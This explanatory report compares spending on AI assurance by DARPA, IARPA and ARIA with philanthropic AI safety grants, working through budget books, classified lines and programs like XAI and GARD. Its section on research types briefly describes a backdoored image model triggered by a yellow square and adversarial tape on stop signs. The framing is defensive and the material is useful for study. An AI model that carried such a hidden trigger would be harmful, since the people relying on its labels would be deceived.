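# How much DARPA, IARPA and ARIA spend on AI assurance, compared with philanthropic funding for AI safety

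## Who are the funders, and what counts as a year's spending?

Governments and private donors fund research on whether people can rely on AI systems and how to keep them from doing harm. Three government agencies run many of the best-known programs: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) in the United States, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in the United Kingdom. The largest private donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

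DARPA mostly publishes the government's budget requests to Congress, ARIA publishes annual accounts, and Coefficient Giving publishes a list of grants. Comparing these figures without converting them can give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten for a single year.

### The funders

DARPA, founded in 1958, is a research agency in the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Congress funds it through the defense budget. Its basic unit is the program, a research effort with one goal, one manager, several funded teams and a fixed end. According to DARPA, program managers define their own programs and set the direction for the "performers", the universities, companies and laboratories that do the research. DARPA also funds smaller efforts, such as challenges with prizes of up to $10 million and "seedlings", which are early projects on ideas that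 most people don't believe in. A total of only the named programs leaves these out. DARPA's budget was $4.409 billion in fiscal 2025, about 3 percent of the department's research budget.

IARPA, which is modeled on DARPA, does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and was founded in 2006, according to an archived IARPA page, or 2007, according to IARPA's *Our Mission*. It starts a program only when it has both a strong research idea and an exceptional person to manage it, and it chooses teams by open competition where it can. Programs typically last three to five years and have measurable end goals, according to IARPA's *Organization*. IARPA passes its results to the intelligence agencies rather than deploying technology itself. Its total budget is not public because the budget books for national intelligence are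 classified.

ARIA is much younger. Parliament provided for it in a 2022 act, and it began work in 2023 with money from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It hires Programme Directors in cohorts. Each director marks out an "opportunity space", a broad area that looks ready for a breakthrough, then designs a multi-year programme within it, with small seed grants alongside. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports 15 programmes and 86 staff at the end of March 2026. The agency spent £152.3 million that year across all its work, from neurotechnology to atmospheric platforms. At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $200 million, or a twentieth of DARPA's budget. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since February 2026, used to run DARPA's Information Innovation Office.

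Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has worked on AI safety since 2015, became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away a total of more than $4 billion across all causes, roughly what DARPA spends in one year. It also directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the name change (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

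Coefficient Giving's staff first choose a cause by asking how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. They then look for the best grants within that cause. For catastrophic risks, they rely on judgment and ranking more than on cost-effectiveness formulas, because a small reduction in the chance of a disaster is hard to measure. A grant can also cover an organization's running costs, which makes it hard to tell how much of the money went to research.

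### What the money buys

*AI assurance* is research meant to give justified confidence that an AI system behaves as required. Most of it falls into four distinct kinds of work.

- Explainability: a model labels a satellite photograph "missile launcher". An explainability method highlights the parts of the image that drove the label, and the analyst discovers that the model was reacting to tire tracks.
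- Robustness: a prankster puts a few strips of tape on a stop sign, and a car's vision system now reads it as a speed limit. Robustness research looks for training methods and defenses that keep the reading correct.
- Trojan detection: someone tampers with a model's training data so that it labels any vehicle with a small yellow square on it as friendly. The model passes every ordinary test, because ordinary test images contain no yellow squares. The detector's job is to find out that a hidden rule exists without knowing what triggers it.
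- Provable safety: engineers write down a mathematical model of a power grid and a rule, say that the voltage must never leave a certain band. They let an AI system control the grid only if it comes with a proof, which a simple program can check, that its actions will keep to the rule. The proof is only as good as the model of the grid.

*Technical AI safety* is research on keeping AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious harm. It excludes policy and governance work. This distinction affects the donors' figures because donors fund a good deal of both.

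AI assurance and technical AI safety overlap only partly. A method for finding trojans in a powerful language model belongs to both. A tool that shows a loan officer why a model turned down an applicant is assurance, but few people would call it a safeguard against serious harm. Research on training a model to accept correction from its operators is clearly technical safety, but it doesn't by itself give grounds for confidence that the training worked. Narrow, middle and broad counts of an agency's AI safety spending therefore give very different totals.

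### Request, commitment, outturn, annualized cost

A **budget request** is the sum that a government asks its legislature for, usually before the year begins. The Trump administration sent Congress an outline of its fiscal 2027 budget on 3 April 2026 and the line-by-line defense figures on 21 April, according to the Congressional Research Service. The request for DARPA was $5.039 billion. Congress can grant more or less, and officials can move money later. The difference tends to be modest for the agency as a whole. The fiscal 2025 request was $4.369 billion, and the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) now records $4.409 billion for that year, less than 1 percent more. The amount for a single program can differ much more from its request, because officials often write the request before they have chosen any teams.

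DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026 has more than one correct value. DARPA's website lists $4.322 billion, the amount in the regular defense budget. The Defense Department adds $467 million from Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending act of July 2025, for a total of $4.789 billion. The same act provided another $698 million for missile defense under the heading "Golden Dome for America - DARPA". The department keeps that money in a separate fund, outside the agency's total, but including it would bring the figure to about $5.49 billion. These differences don't change the picture for AI research much.

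A **commitment** is money that a funder promises over several years through a grant, a contract or a program announcement. Commitments are the easiest numbers to find because funders like to announce them, but they vary a lot in firmness. A signed contract binds the funder to some extent, whereas an announced program budget is closer to a plan, and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, writes that its directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect the funding.

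An **outturn** is the money a body actually spent in a year, according to its accounts. ARIA's outturn for 2025–26 was £152.3 million, well below its authorised limit of about £184 million. The agency says it does not try to spend up to the limit. It spent £128.5 million of the total on research and development, £10.4 million on staff, and nearly all the rest on other operating expenses. Its spending for the year can therefore be reported as £152 million in total or £129 million on research and development.

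DARPA has no equally clear figure. The department's "actuals" column measures total obligational authority, which is roughly the value of the contracts and other obligations that a year's money allows. Congress normally gives the department two years to commit research money, and payments can continue for several years after that. DARPA's "actual" for fiscal 2025 is therefore somewhere between a commitment and a final record of spending.

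An **annualized cost** is a multi-year commitment divided by the number of years it covers. Analysts use it when a funder publishes no yearly figures. It assumes level spending, which is rare in research programs because teams start slowly, spend most in the middle and then wind down.

Suppose that an agency plans a four-year, $40 million program. Months before it starts, officials ask for $12 million for the first year. The agency then signs every contract in that year, but the paperwork lasts until spring and the teams have to hire people before they can send any bills, so only $4 million goes out. The whole program might look like this, in millions of dollars:

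| Year | Request | Commitment | Outturn | Annualized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The agency's spending on the program in year one is $12 million, $40 million, $4 million or $10 million, depending on the column. In real programs, requests seldom add up this neatly, and DARPA often contracts in phases, with options for the later ones, so part of the $40 million would depend on DARPA exercising those options. The choice of column makes no difference over the program's lifetime in this example, but it matters a great deal for a single year, especially when a funder is growing quickly, because many of its programs are then in their first year.

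ARIA's commitments and spending moved in opposite directions between 2024–25 and 2025–26. In 2024–25 it signed new agreements worth £295 million and spent £30.7 million, of which only £16.5 million was research and development. In 2025–26 it signed agreements worth £221 million, a quarter less, and spent £152.3 million, five times as much. Its spending grew faster that year than in any previous year, though its commitments alone would suggest that it had slowed down. I expect spending to be the better guide to how much research was going on, and commitments to what comes next.

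Philanthropic grants usually appear as commitments, so a three-year grant counts in full under its award date, even if the recipient spends most of it later. This makes a donor's annual totals uneven, and a fair comparison with an agency has to use either commitments or annualized costs for both funders.

### Three calendars

The US government's fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. ARIA's year runs from 1 April to 31 March. Coefficient Giving describes its giving by calendar year. In the usual shorthand, "fiscal 2025" means the US year, "2025–26" the British one, and "2025" alone the calendar year. These three years overlap for only six months, from April to September 2025.

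The mismatch between fiscal and calendar years makes little difference for DARPA. Calendar 2025 contains nine months of fiscal 2025 and three of fiscal 2026. Three quarters of the fiscal 2025 figure of $4.409 billion plus one quarter of the fiscal 2026 figure of $4.789 billion is $4.50 billion, 2 percent above the fiscal 2025 figure.

The same arithmetic lowers ARIA's figure by a fifth, from the £152.3 million in its accounts to about £122 million (a quarter of its 2024–25 outturn plus three quarters of its 2025–26 outturn). This estimate is rough because it assumes level spending within each year. ARIA's spending rose fivefold between the two years, so it was probably spending much faster each March than it had been the previous April.

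## What do public records show, and what do they hide?

DARPA publishes a book each year explaining its budget request to Congress. For an ordinary program, the book gives a dollar amount for each of three years, and no other public record comes as close to showing what the agency spends on one kind of research. These amounts appear only at the lowest of five levels, and the figures at higher levels combine AI with a lot of other things.

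### From the appropriation to the program

The top level is the appropriation, the account Congress puts the money into. DARPA draws on account 0400, which pays for defense research outside the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force. It shares the account with the Missile Defense Agency, Special Operations Command and more than a dozen other bodies. According to the Department of War, the account totaled $36.9 billion in fiscal 2025, and DARPA's share was 12 percent.

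The Department of Defense divides each research appropriation into eight budget activities, according to its *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*. Nearly all of DARPA's money falls in the first three, which are basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. These categories are based on how close the work is to use rather than on its subject, so basic research on machine learning goes into the same total as basic research on battlefield medicine.

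The program element comes next. It is the numbered line through which the Defense Department asks Congress for research money. In 0601101E, the number for Defense Research Sciences, "06" stands for research and development, "01" for basic research and "E" for DARPA. DARPA requested $432.347 million for this element for fiscal 2018, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), a standard form that every program element has. The request covered mathematics, computing, cybersecurity, electronics, materials and a mixed group called Transformative Sciences, so the total is still of little use for finding AI spending.

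DARPA splits each element into projects. The largest project in this element was Math and Computer Sciences (CCS-02), with a request of $169.069 million, 39 percent of the total. It included AI research along with social science, software engineering and awards to young professors.

The program paragraph is the lowest level of detail in DARPA's budget books. One of the first in CCS-02 is for Building Resource Adaptive Software from Specifications (BRASS), a program on software that adjusts itself when the computer it runs on changes. DARPA listed $17.343 million for fiscal 2016, $17.419 million for 2017 and $17.450 million for 2018, then described what the teams had done and would do next. It didn't name the teams or give each one's share. It also left the lifetime cost blank, so anyone who wants that figure has to add up the yearly amounts from successive books.

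Even a single paragraph in the public record can combine AI assurance with other work. DARPA had four plans for its BRASS program in fiscal 2018. One was to use formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to verify that the software's changes to itself were correct. The other three were about real-time updates, automatic program writing and continuous testing. Anyone counting only the verification work has to guess its share of the program's $17.450 million.

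### A request that was 7 percent too high

Each fiscal year's funding appears in three successive budget books, first as a request, then as an estimate for the year in progress, and finally as a recorded amount. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) records that Defense Research Sciences received $403.448 million in fiscal 2018, $28.899 million (6.7 percent) less than requested.

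Congress cut $14.510 million of that through general reductions. DARPA moved another $2.638 million to other lines by "reprogramming", which means shifting money after Congress has granted it. The remaining $11.751 million went to two federal schemes that reserve a share of agencies' research budgets for small companies. That money left the element but still paid for research, some of it possibly on the same subjects. Adding it back gives $415.2 million, 4 percent below the request.

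The 7 percent wasn't spread evenly:

| Project (millions of dollars, fiscal 2018) | Request | Recorded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math and Computer Sciences | 169.1 | 174.7 | +3% |
| Cyber Sciences | 41.2 | 44.1 | +7% |
| Electronic Sciences | 86.6 | 69.0 | −20% |
| Materials Sciences | 75.6 | 65.7 | −13% |
| Transformative Sciences | 59.9 | 50.0 | −16% |
| Whole element | 432.3 | 403.4 | −7% |

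The Math and Computer Sciences project, which includes the AI research, ended up with more money than DARPA had requested. An analyst who lowered the request to account for the 7 percent gap would have estimated $158 million, which is about 10 percent too low and less accurate than the original request.

DARPA's request also seems to have been unusually far from the recorded amount in fiscal 2018. HigherGov, a company that sells data on government contracting, lists the element's recorded amounts in *Defense Research Sciences*. They were 1.5 percent below DARPA's requests in fiscal 2017, 0.4 percent above in 2019 and 1.0 percent below in 2020. Over all four years, the requests exceeded the recorded amounts by about 2 percent. The fiscal 2018 request was 20 percent above what the department had planned a year earlier, which might be why Congress cut it more, though one case can't establish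 that.

Errors are larger for individual programs. DARPA requested $16.400 million for its Human Social Systems work in fiscal 2018 and recorded $18.767 million, 14 percent more, while the Young Faculty Award received exactly the $17.000 million requested. Requests also omit money that Congress adds. For fiscal 2019, Congress cut the element by $14.450 million and added $15.000 million for "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence". The two changes almost cancel out in the element's total, but the addition was about 8 percent of that year's Math and Computer Sciences budget.

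So budget requests look accurate enough for estimating a whole program element's total over several years, where an error of 2 or 3 percent is small next to the uncertainty about what counts as AI assurance. For one program in one year, an error of 15 percent wouldn't be surprising.

Forecasts are a worse guide to actual spending. DARPA used to publish planned amounts for the four years after each budget request. In March 2019 it expected to spend $382.423 million on Defense Research Sciences in fiscal 2024, but the recorded figure was $280.494 million. According to HigherGov, the Defense Department gave no such forecasts with its fiscal 2026 request.

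### Why programs are hard to follow

Collecting a program's yearly amounts would be simple if the program stayed where it was. Often it doesn't.

In 2017 DARPA's research on electronics beyond the limits of silicon ("Beyond Scaling") was part of the Electronic Sciences project. For fiscal 2019 it became a separate project with $51.1 million, up from nothing the year before, while Electronic Sciences fell from $69.0 million to $41.0 million. Much of the change was relabeling, though the two budget lines look like a new initiative and a deep cut when read separately.

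Something similar happened to cybersecurity research, and here it could affect an estimate of AI spending. The Cyber Sciences project fell from $44.1 million in fiscal 2018 to $12.8 million in 2019 and zero in the 2020 request. Meanwhile, DARPA added cyber threats to its description of Math and Computer Sciences and requested $32.2 million more for that project in 2020 than its 2019 level. DARPA attributed the whole program element's increase to "expansion of Artificial Intelligence initiatives", and that is probably the main cause. But part of the growth in Math and Computer Sciences may be cyber work that used to have its own budget line.

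The names of headings also change. In its 2017 book, DARPA explained that the programs under Human Social Systems had previously been under Knowledge Representation. The 2019 book's description omits this, so someone who read only that book would have no reason to look for the older heading.

Public records don't describe some work separately. DARPA published a single amount for the Young Faculty Award, which paid for research in fifteen topic areas, including "Machine Learning and Many Body Physics". For fiscal 2019, Human Social Systems, a program mostly about testing social science, planned to measure bias in systems trained on different data. That is arguably AI assurance, but a search for programs with "AI" in the title would miss it.

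Budget books eventually drop finished projects. A project on biology and computing spent its last $3.0 million in fiscal 2016. The 2017 book still listed it, with zeros for later years, but the 2019 book did not. A complete spending history therefore requires every year's book.

### The fiscal 2026 reorganization

These changes were small compared with the one for fiscal 2026, when DARPA replaced all of its research elements at once. It requested nothing under 0601101E. The Department of War's list for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, still shows thirteen old DARPA research elements, each with an amount for fiscal 2025 and nothing afterwards. Eight new ones start in fiscal 2026. One of these, Effects, received $13.7 million in its first year and has no request for its second.

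The department doesn't match old elements to new ones in the list. The totals by budget activity do carry across the break, however, and adding up the elements gives this:

| DARPA research (millions of dollars) | Fiscal 2025, recorded | Fiscal 2026, enacted and planned | Fiscal 2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366.2 | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| Applied research | 1,519.8 | 2,082.6 | 2,098.8 |
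| Advanced technology development | 2,254.3 | 2,219.0 | 2,439.5 |
| Total | 4,140.3 | 4,659.2 | 4,925.9 |
| Number of elements | 13 | 8 | 7 |

The 2026 column includes the $467 million from the July 2025 tax and spending act. The 2027 column shows only the amount requested, because Congress had not passed that year's defense appropriation when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request.

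Basic research spending is easy to trace because two old budget elements became one, Emerging Opportunities (0601122E). Applied research is much harder. An analyst could guess that AI work was in the old element called Information & Communications Technology, which had $353 million in fiscal 2025. But the new applied elements have names like Warfighting Performance and "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics". The second alone has $1.57 billion, a third of DARPA's research money for 2026.

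Below the element level, the old and new budgets can be linked only by matching descriptions. HigherGov's summary of the old element lists programs such as TRACTOR, which translates C code into the safer language Rust, and expMath, which applies AI to mathematics. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a project, again called Math and Computer Sciences, that includes translating old code to safer languages and "AI-driven mathematics". These are almost certainly the same programs. The project also includes "AI assurance", with no program name attached. PROVERS, a formal verification program in the old element, has no obvious counterpart in the new project. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes formal-methods work in a different new element, which may be related or may come from a different program. HigherGov wrote all of these summaries, so DARPA's own book is the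 better authority wherever a match is in doubt.

The new lines also start from zero, which makes old work look new. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026), written by a defense market analyst, reproduces the official figures for two large new projects, with 0.0 for fiscal 2024 and 2025. A note under the table labels them new starts, although according to the article they take over work from an older element.

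The fiscal 2027 list shows one year in the old structure and two in the new one. The last amount for 0601101E under the old structure is $279.971 million. If the department keeps its three-year format, the next edition will omit the old numbers.

### Classified programs

The spending discussed so far includes only what DARPA describes publicly. The agency also has classified programs, and it publishes a total for some of them without any description.

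The clearest example is the Network-Centric Warfare Technology element. In DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), one of its three projects is labelled "NET-CLS: Classified". By March 2019 that label was gone, and the element had a project called NET-06 with the same name as the element itself. The mission statement in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for that element describes the other two projects but not NET-06. DARPA attributed part of the element's requested increase for fiscal 2020 to "classified program expansion". DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for its command and communications element uses the same phrase.

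The successor to NET-06 is DAT-06, which again has the same name as its element, DARPA Advanced Technology Development. The fiscal 2026 request for this classified project was $974.036 million, according to Forecast International. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* lists a request of $1,733.5 million for the whole element, so the project was 56 percent of it. That share has hardly changed from 53 percent in fiscal 2011 and 54 percent in 2018. The dollar amount has grown more than eightfold since 2011, though some of that growth may come from DARPA combining classified work from several old elements. DARPA did not forecast this growth, and in 2019 it expected NET-06 to shrink to $10 million by fiscal 2024.

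If Congress granted the request in full, DAT-06 is about a fifth of DARPA's budget for fiscal 2026. Outsiders can't know how much of DAT-06, if any, goes to AI assurance. A large share seems unlikely because its predecessor was about networked warfare. But even 2 percent would be about $19 million a year, more than DARPA requested for the whole BRASS program in fiscal 2018. A total based on the open paragraphs is therefore a minimum.

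Intelligence budgets are even more secret. Section 601 of the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007 requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total amount Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The president can waive or postpone the disclosure by telling Congress that it would damage national security. In 2010 Congress also required disclosure of the total the president requests. The law doesn't require a breakdown by agency.

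Congress appropriated $76.5 billion for fiscal 2024 for the CIA and the national programs of the other intelligence agencies. IARPA's budget is part of that total but isn't listed separately, so the public can't look it up as they can DARPA's, and any estimate has to start from individual programs. Defense budget documents don't help either. The Department of War lists a "Classified Organization" in the same research account as DARPA, with $8.76 billion in fiscal 2025, about twice DARPA's budget. The department doesn't break that amount down or identify the organization or organizations that receive it.

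### Contracts, solicitations and audits

Contract records can fill some of these gaps because they show who does the research. The U.S. government's public database, USAspending.gov, lists the recipient, date and amount of unclassified federal awards. These awards can be hard to match to a program because the short description may not include the program's name, and the agency that signs the contract is often not the one that pays for the research.

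The Pentagon's online reading room for Freedom of Information Act releases has a list of awards that DARPA funded in 2007. It is a good model for public records because each row links a contract to a performer, a DARPA program and an amount. The University of Pennsylvania got $422,000 and Stanford $359,000 for Learning Locomotion, a program on walking robots. The Air Force Research Laboratory awarded both contracts for DARPA, so a search for contracts that DARPA itself awarded would miss them. Other agencies also sign contracts for IARPA, so a search for IARPA's own contracts would have the same problem, and IARPA has no budget book to check the results against.

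Solicitations, the documents in which an agency invites proposals, explain what a program is supposed to do better than what it costs. In one that accepted proposals until March 2026, DARPA's microelectronics office wrote only that it expected "multiple awards" and that the funding would be "6.1, 6.2, and/or 6.3", the Defense Department's shorthand for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. Money for a single solicitation can thus come from three budget activities, and so from at least three program elements. DARPA could make the awards as contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or "other transactions" (flexible agreements outside the normal purchasing rules), so the awards can be spread across different kinds of records.

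Audits are the most reliable of these records and the least detailed. DARPA lists its agency financial report for fiscal 2024 on its *Budgets* page. Such statements can show whether the agency's accounts are sound, but they cover the agency as a whole, and auditors don't need to decide which programs are about AI.

The most workable method is probably to take yearly amounts from the program paragraphs, use contracts to check that each program existed and who worked on it, and use announced totals only where no paragraph exists. Most of the evidence for IARPA consists of announced totals.

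### ARIA and the donors

ARIA publishes data on its contracts and payments every quarter, but nothing like DARPA's program paragraphs. The data include the projects ARIA funds, so a reader can identify who received money, which DARPA's book doesn't allow. As of April 2025, the *Reporting and policies* page also had ARIA's annual report, its corporate plan and a list of upcoming procurement.

The quarterly commentary is much less precise than the data. In one update, ARIA reported awarding £110 million to 82 projects. That figure covered its provable safety programme, Safeguarded AI, as well as a programme on cheaper computing hardware and three research areas that include climate and robotics. To find the amount for AI, readers have to check the contracts or the annual accounts.

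ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets the public request documents from most British public bodies. People can still request environmental information from it under separate regulations, but these are of little use for finding out what it spends on AI safety. The act does cover the department that funds ARIA and the public universities that receive its grants, so some requests could go to them, although they can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality. DARPA is subject to the American equivalent, under which the 2007 list of awards was released, but that law lets agencies withhold classified material. DARPA therefore has the stronger legal duty to answer questions about unclassified work, although ARIA voluntarily discloses more about its recipients.

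Donors face the fewest disclosure rules. Coefficient Giving's public grant list is better than any of the government records in one respect, because it links an amount to a recipient and a purpose. But publishing it is voluntary, and Coefficient Giving decides which grants to include, how to describe them and when to post them. It could leave out a grant because the recipient works on something sensitive, or add it long after the decision.

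Private foundations in the United States must file Form 990-PF with the Internal Revenue Service every year. The form is public and lists the grants the foundation paid. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, files one. The form records payments made during the year, whereas Coefficient Giving's grant list records commitments, so the two won't match year by year even if both are complete. A foundation that uses the calendar year must file by the following May but can extend the deadline to November.

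Donors can also give in ways that are harder to trace. Many use donor-advised funds, accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity lists these grants in its tax return without naming the donor behind each one. A donor who gives through an ordinary company doesn't file a foundation return. Recipients' tax returns may not identify donors either, because American public charities report their total contributions but can leave donors' names out of the public copy.

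Because of these delays, the most recent year of donor grants will usually look smaller than it really was, and the total will rise as donors post more grants and file their returns. DARPA's latest figures are more likely to be too high, because they are requests, which Congress and the small-business schemes usually reduce. A comparison for 2025 or 2026 based on current records will therefore probably understate the donors' share.

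## How much has DARPA spent on explainable, robust and verifiable AI?

DARPA has probably spent between $250 million and $430 million since fiscal 2017 on six programs that aim mainly to make AI systems explainable, robust or verifiable. Budget lines account for $179 million of this. The rest is estimated from what DARPA pays for similar programs, though its budget books for fiscal 2021 onward probably contain official amounts for most of it.

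The evidence has three grades. A *budget line* is a yearly amount that DARPA published for the program by name. A *sum of awards* is the total value of the contracts that DARPA or the winners have announced, and it is usually too low because many awards go unannounced. An *inference* is an estimate based on comparable programs.

### Explainable AI (XAI)

DARPA started XAI so that users could understand AI systems, trust them when warranted, and manage them. Its teams built models that produce reasons for their outputs, and interfaces that present those reasons in a form users can follow. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed the questions a user should be able to answer, such as why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error.

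Scherlis, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described three ways to get explanations. One is to train a neural network so that its internal features correspond to things a person can name, such as wheels or windows. Another is to use models that people can read directly, such as a diagram of causes and effects. The third is to leave the original model alone, feed it many slightly altered inputs, and fit a simpler model to its answers.

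DARPA formulated the program in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and ran the research from May 2017 to 2021. According to XAITK, a website that collects the program's software, the work had three parts: building explainable systems, studying the psychology of explanation, and testing the systems on data analysis and autonomous machines. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology.

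DARPA's yearly amounts for XAI changed from one budget book to the next. In millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | May 2017 book | February 2018 book | March 2019 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.000 (estimate) | 11.090 (recorded) | |
| 2018 | 23.840 (request) | 18.446 (estimate) | 17.446 (recorded) |
| 2019 | | 22.000 (request) | 18.830 (estimate) |
| 2020 | | | 26.050 (request) |

The latest figures for each year total $73.4 million, while the earliest total $82.9 million, 13 percent more. Most of that gap comes from fiscal 2018 and has little to do with DARPA spending less than it planned.

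In May 2017 DARPA listed six tasks for XAI in fiscal 2018. Three were about explanation. The other three were to make autonomous machines predictable in uncertain environments, give machines common sense about the physical world, and form teams of people and computers. The program had until recently been called Understanding Machine Intelligence, which fits this mix of tasks better. By February 2018 DARPA had moved the work on autonomous machines to a new program, Assured Autonomy, which it described as an outgrowth of XAI. Its plans for another new program, Human-Machine Symbiosis, included the tasks on common sense and teams in nearly the same words.

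These programs all belonged to one budget project, and DARPA kept the project's fiscal 2018 total at $82.108 million in both budget books. Assured Autonomy got $14.700 million of that total, which exactly equals the combined cuts to XAI ($5.394 million) and two language-processing programs ($6.394 million and $2.912 million). So about a third of Assured Autonomy's first budget came from XAI, and adding that budget to XAI's original request would count the $5.394 million twice.

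When the year closed, DARPA recorded $12.9 million less for the project than it had estimated, mainly because it had to set aside money for small companies. Nearly all of the cut came from the language programs. The amount for XAI fell by exactly $1 million and the amount for Assured Autonomy rose by exactly $1 million, so their total stayed at $33.146 million. The combined figure is therefore more reliable than the figure for either program.

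The fiscal 2020 figure for XAI is the amount DARPA requested, and the fiscal 2021 figure is missing. For fiscal 2019, DARPA's estimate for XAI was 14 percent lower than the amount it had requested a year earlier, so a reasonable low figure for fiscal 2020 is 15 percent below the request, or $22.1 million.

The best way to estimate XAI's fiscal 2021 funding is to look at how DARPA winds programs down. Four other programs in the same budget books, on cyber operations, resilient networks, fault-tolerant computing and translation, received 17 to 44 percent as much in their last listed year as in the year before. Applying those shares to XAI gives an estimate of $4 million to $11 million for fiscal 2021, which brings its lifetime cost to between $73 million and $85 million.

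Contract sizes roughly support the estimate. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company that led one of the teams, announced a contract worth close to $8 million over four years. Twelve contracts of that size would cost $96 million, somewhat more than the estimate. Dividing the estimate by twelve gives $6 million to $7 million per team, before subtracting what DARPA paid for testing and program support. Charles River's contract was probably a little larger than average, or it included options for later work that DARPA didn't fully use.

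*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reviewed the results as the program ended. It reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only the decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they helped most when the AI was wrong. Explanations that took a lot of effort to read could make performance worse.

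These findings are useful to anyone designing software for analysts or pilots. Assurance also requires explanations to accurately describe what the model did, which a study of user performance can't establish by itself. A persuasive but false explanation could make users more confident without making the system safer.

### Assured Autonomy

Assured Autonomy aimed to guarantee that machines that learn, such as self-driving vehicles and drones, stay safe in environments that engineers can't fully predict. Its teams combined mathematical proof, simulation and monitoring during operation, because existing methods for verifying safety worked only for systems that don't learn.

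The central idea is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a requirement. Suppose a delivery drone must never come within ten meters of a person. The argument might depend on the drone's vision model spotting people reliably, and the evidence for that might come from tests in clear weather. That evidence would not apply in fog. Under DARPA's planned approach, a monitor on the drone would detect that the images no longer resembled the training data, and the software would re-evaluate the argument during the flight. The drone could then slow down or land. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls this "continual assurance".

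DARPA recorded $15.7 million for the program in fiscal 2018, estimated $17.52 million for 2019 and requested $25.55 million for 2020. These figures total $58.8 million. The fiscal 2020 plans included formal verification methods that work at larger scale, monitors like those described above, and trials on several military platforms.

The summary from the Pentagon's testing office still listed a DARPA project lead in May 2022, so the program probably ran for at least four years. Its spending in fiscal 2021 and 2022 has to be estimated. Excluding final years, XAI, Assured Autonomy and a later program called ANSR have ten years of budget lines between them, ranging from $9.6 million to $26.1 million a year. If the program received $10 million to $26 million in fiscal 2021 and between zero and $11 million in a final year in 2022, its lifetime cost was $65 million to $96 million. DARPA's budget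 paragraphs don't give the number of teams.

### Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)

GARD aimed to protect machine learning systems from inputs designed to fool them, like the taped stop sign. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a system vulnerable, along with defenses that work against many kinds of attack, not just the one their designers had in mind.

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, in 2019. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team. Dataversity, a trade publication, quoted them describing the award as "four-year, multimillion-dollar", which is too vague to include in a total.

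GARD's budget line is hard to find because the program isn't listed in the project that included XAI and Assured Autonomy. In the fiscal 2020 request, that project's eight programs add up to its total of $161.168 million without GARD. The programs in the neighboring computer hardware project also add up to that project's total without it. DARPA most likely paid for GARD from its cybersecurity project or from basic research.

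In its February 2018 budget book, DARPA requested $9.000 million for "Adversarial AI for RF", a program to protect AI in military radio and electronic warfare systems against spoofing and, where possible, have it explain its recommendations. A year later the program was no longer listed, and the two programs left in its project accounted for the entire fiscal 2019 estimate. DARPA may have made the idea part of GARD, whose solicitation came out in 2019, or dropped it. Either way, the $9 million doesn't belong in a total of spending, although a total based on requests would include it.

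GARD's total cost can therefore only be estimated. If its four full years cost $10 million to $26 million each and a short final year cost $2 million to $11 million, the total is between $42 million and $115 million. The upper end assumes a budget at the top of the range every year, which none of the three programs with budget lines had. It seems more likely that GARD cost about as much as XAI or less.

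Through GARD, DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and software tools so that other researchers could check whether a proposed defense works. Many defenses had failed against new attacks soon after publication, and a common testbed makes such failures easier to find. Harper (2024) reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* that the agency was handing technology from the program to military users by March 2024.

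### Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)

ANSR is testing whether AI systems become more trustworthy when they combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. DARPA hopes these hybrids will handle situations unlike their training data and provide evidence that they can be trusted.

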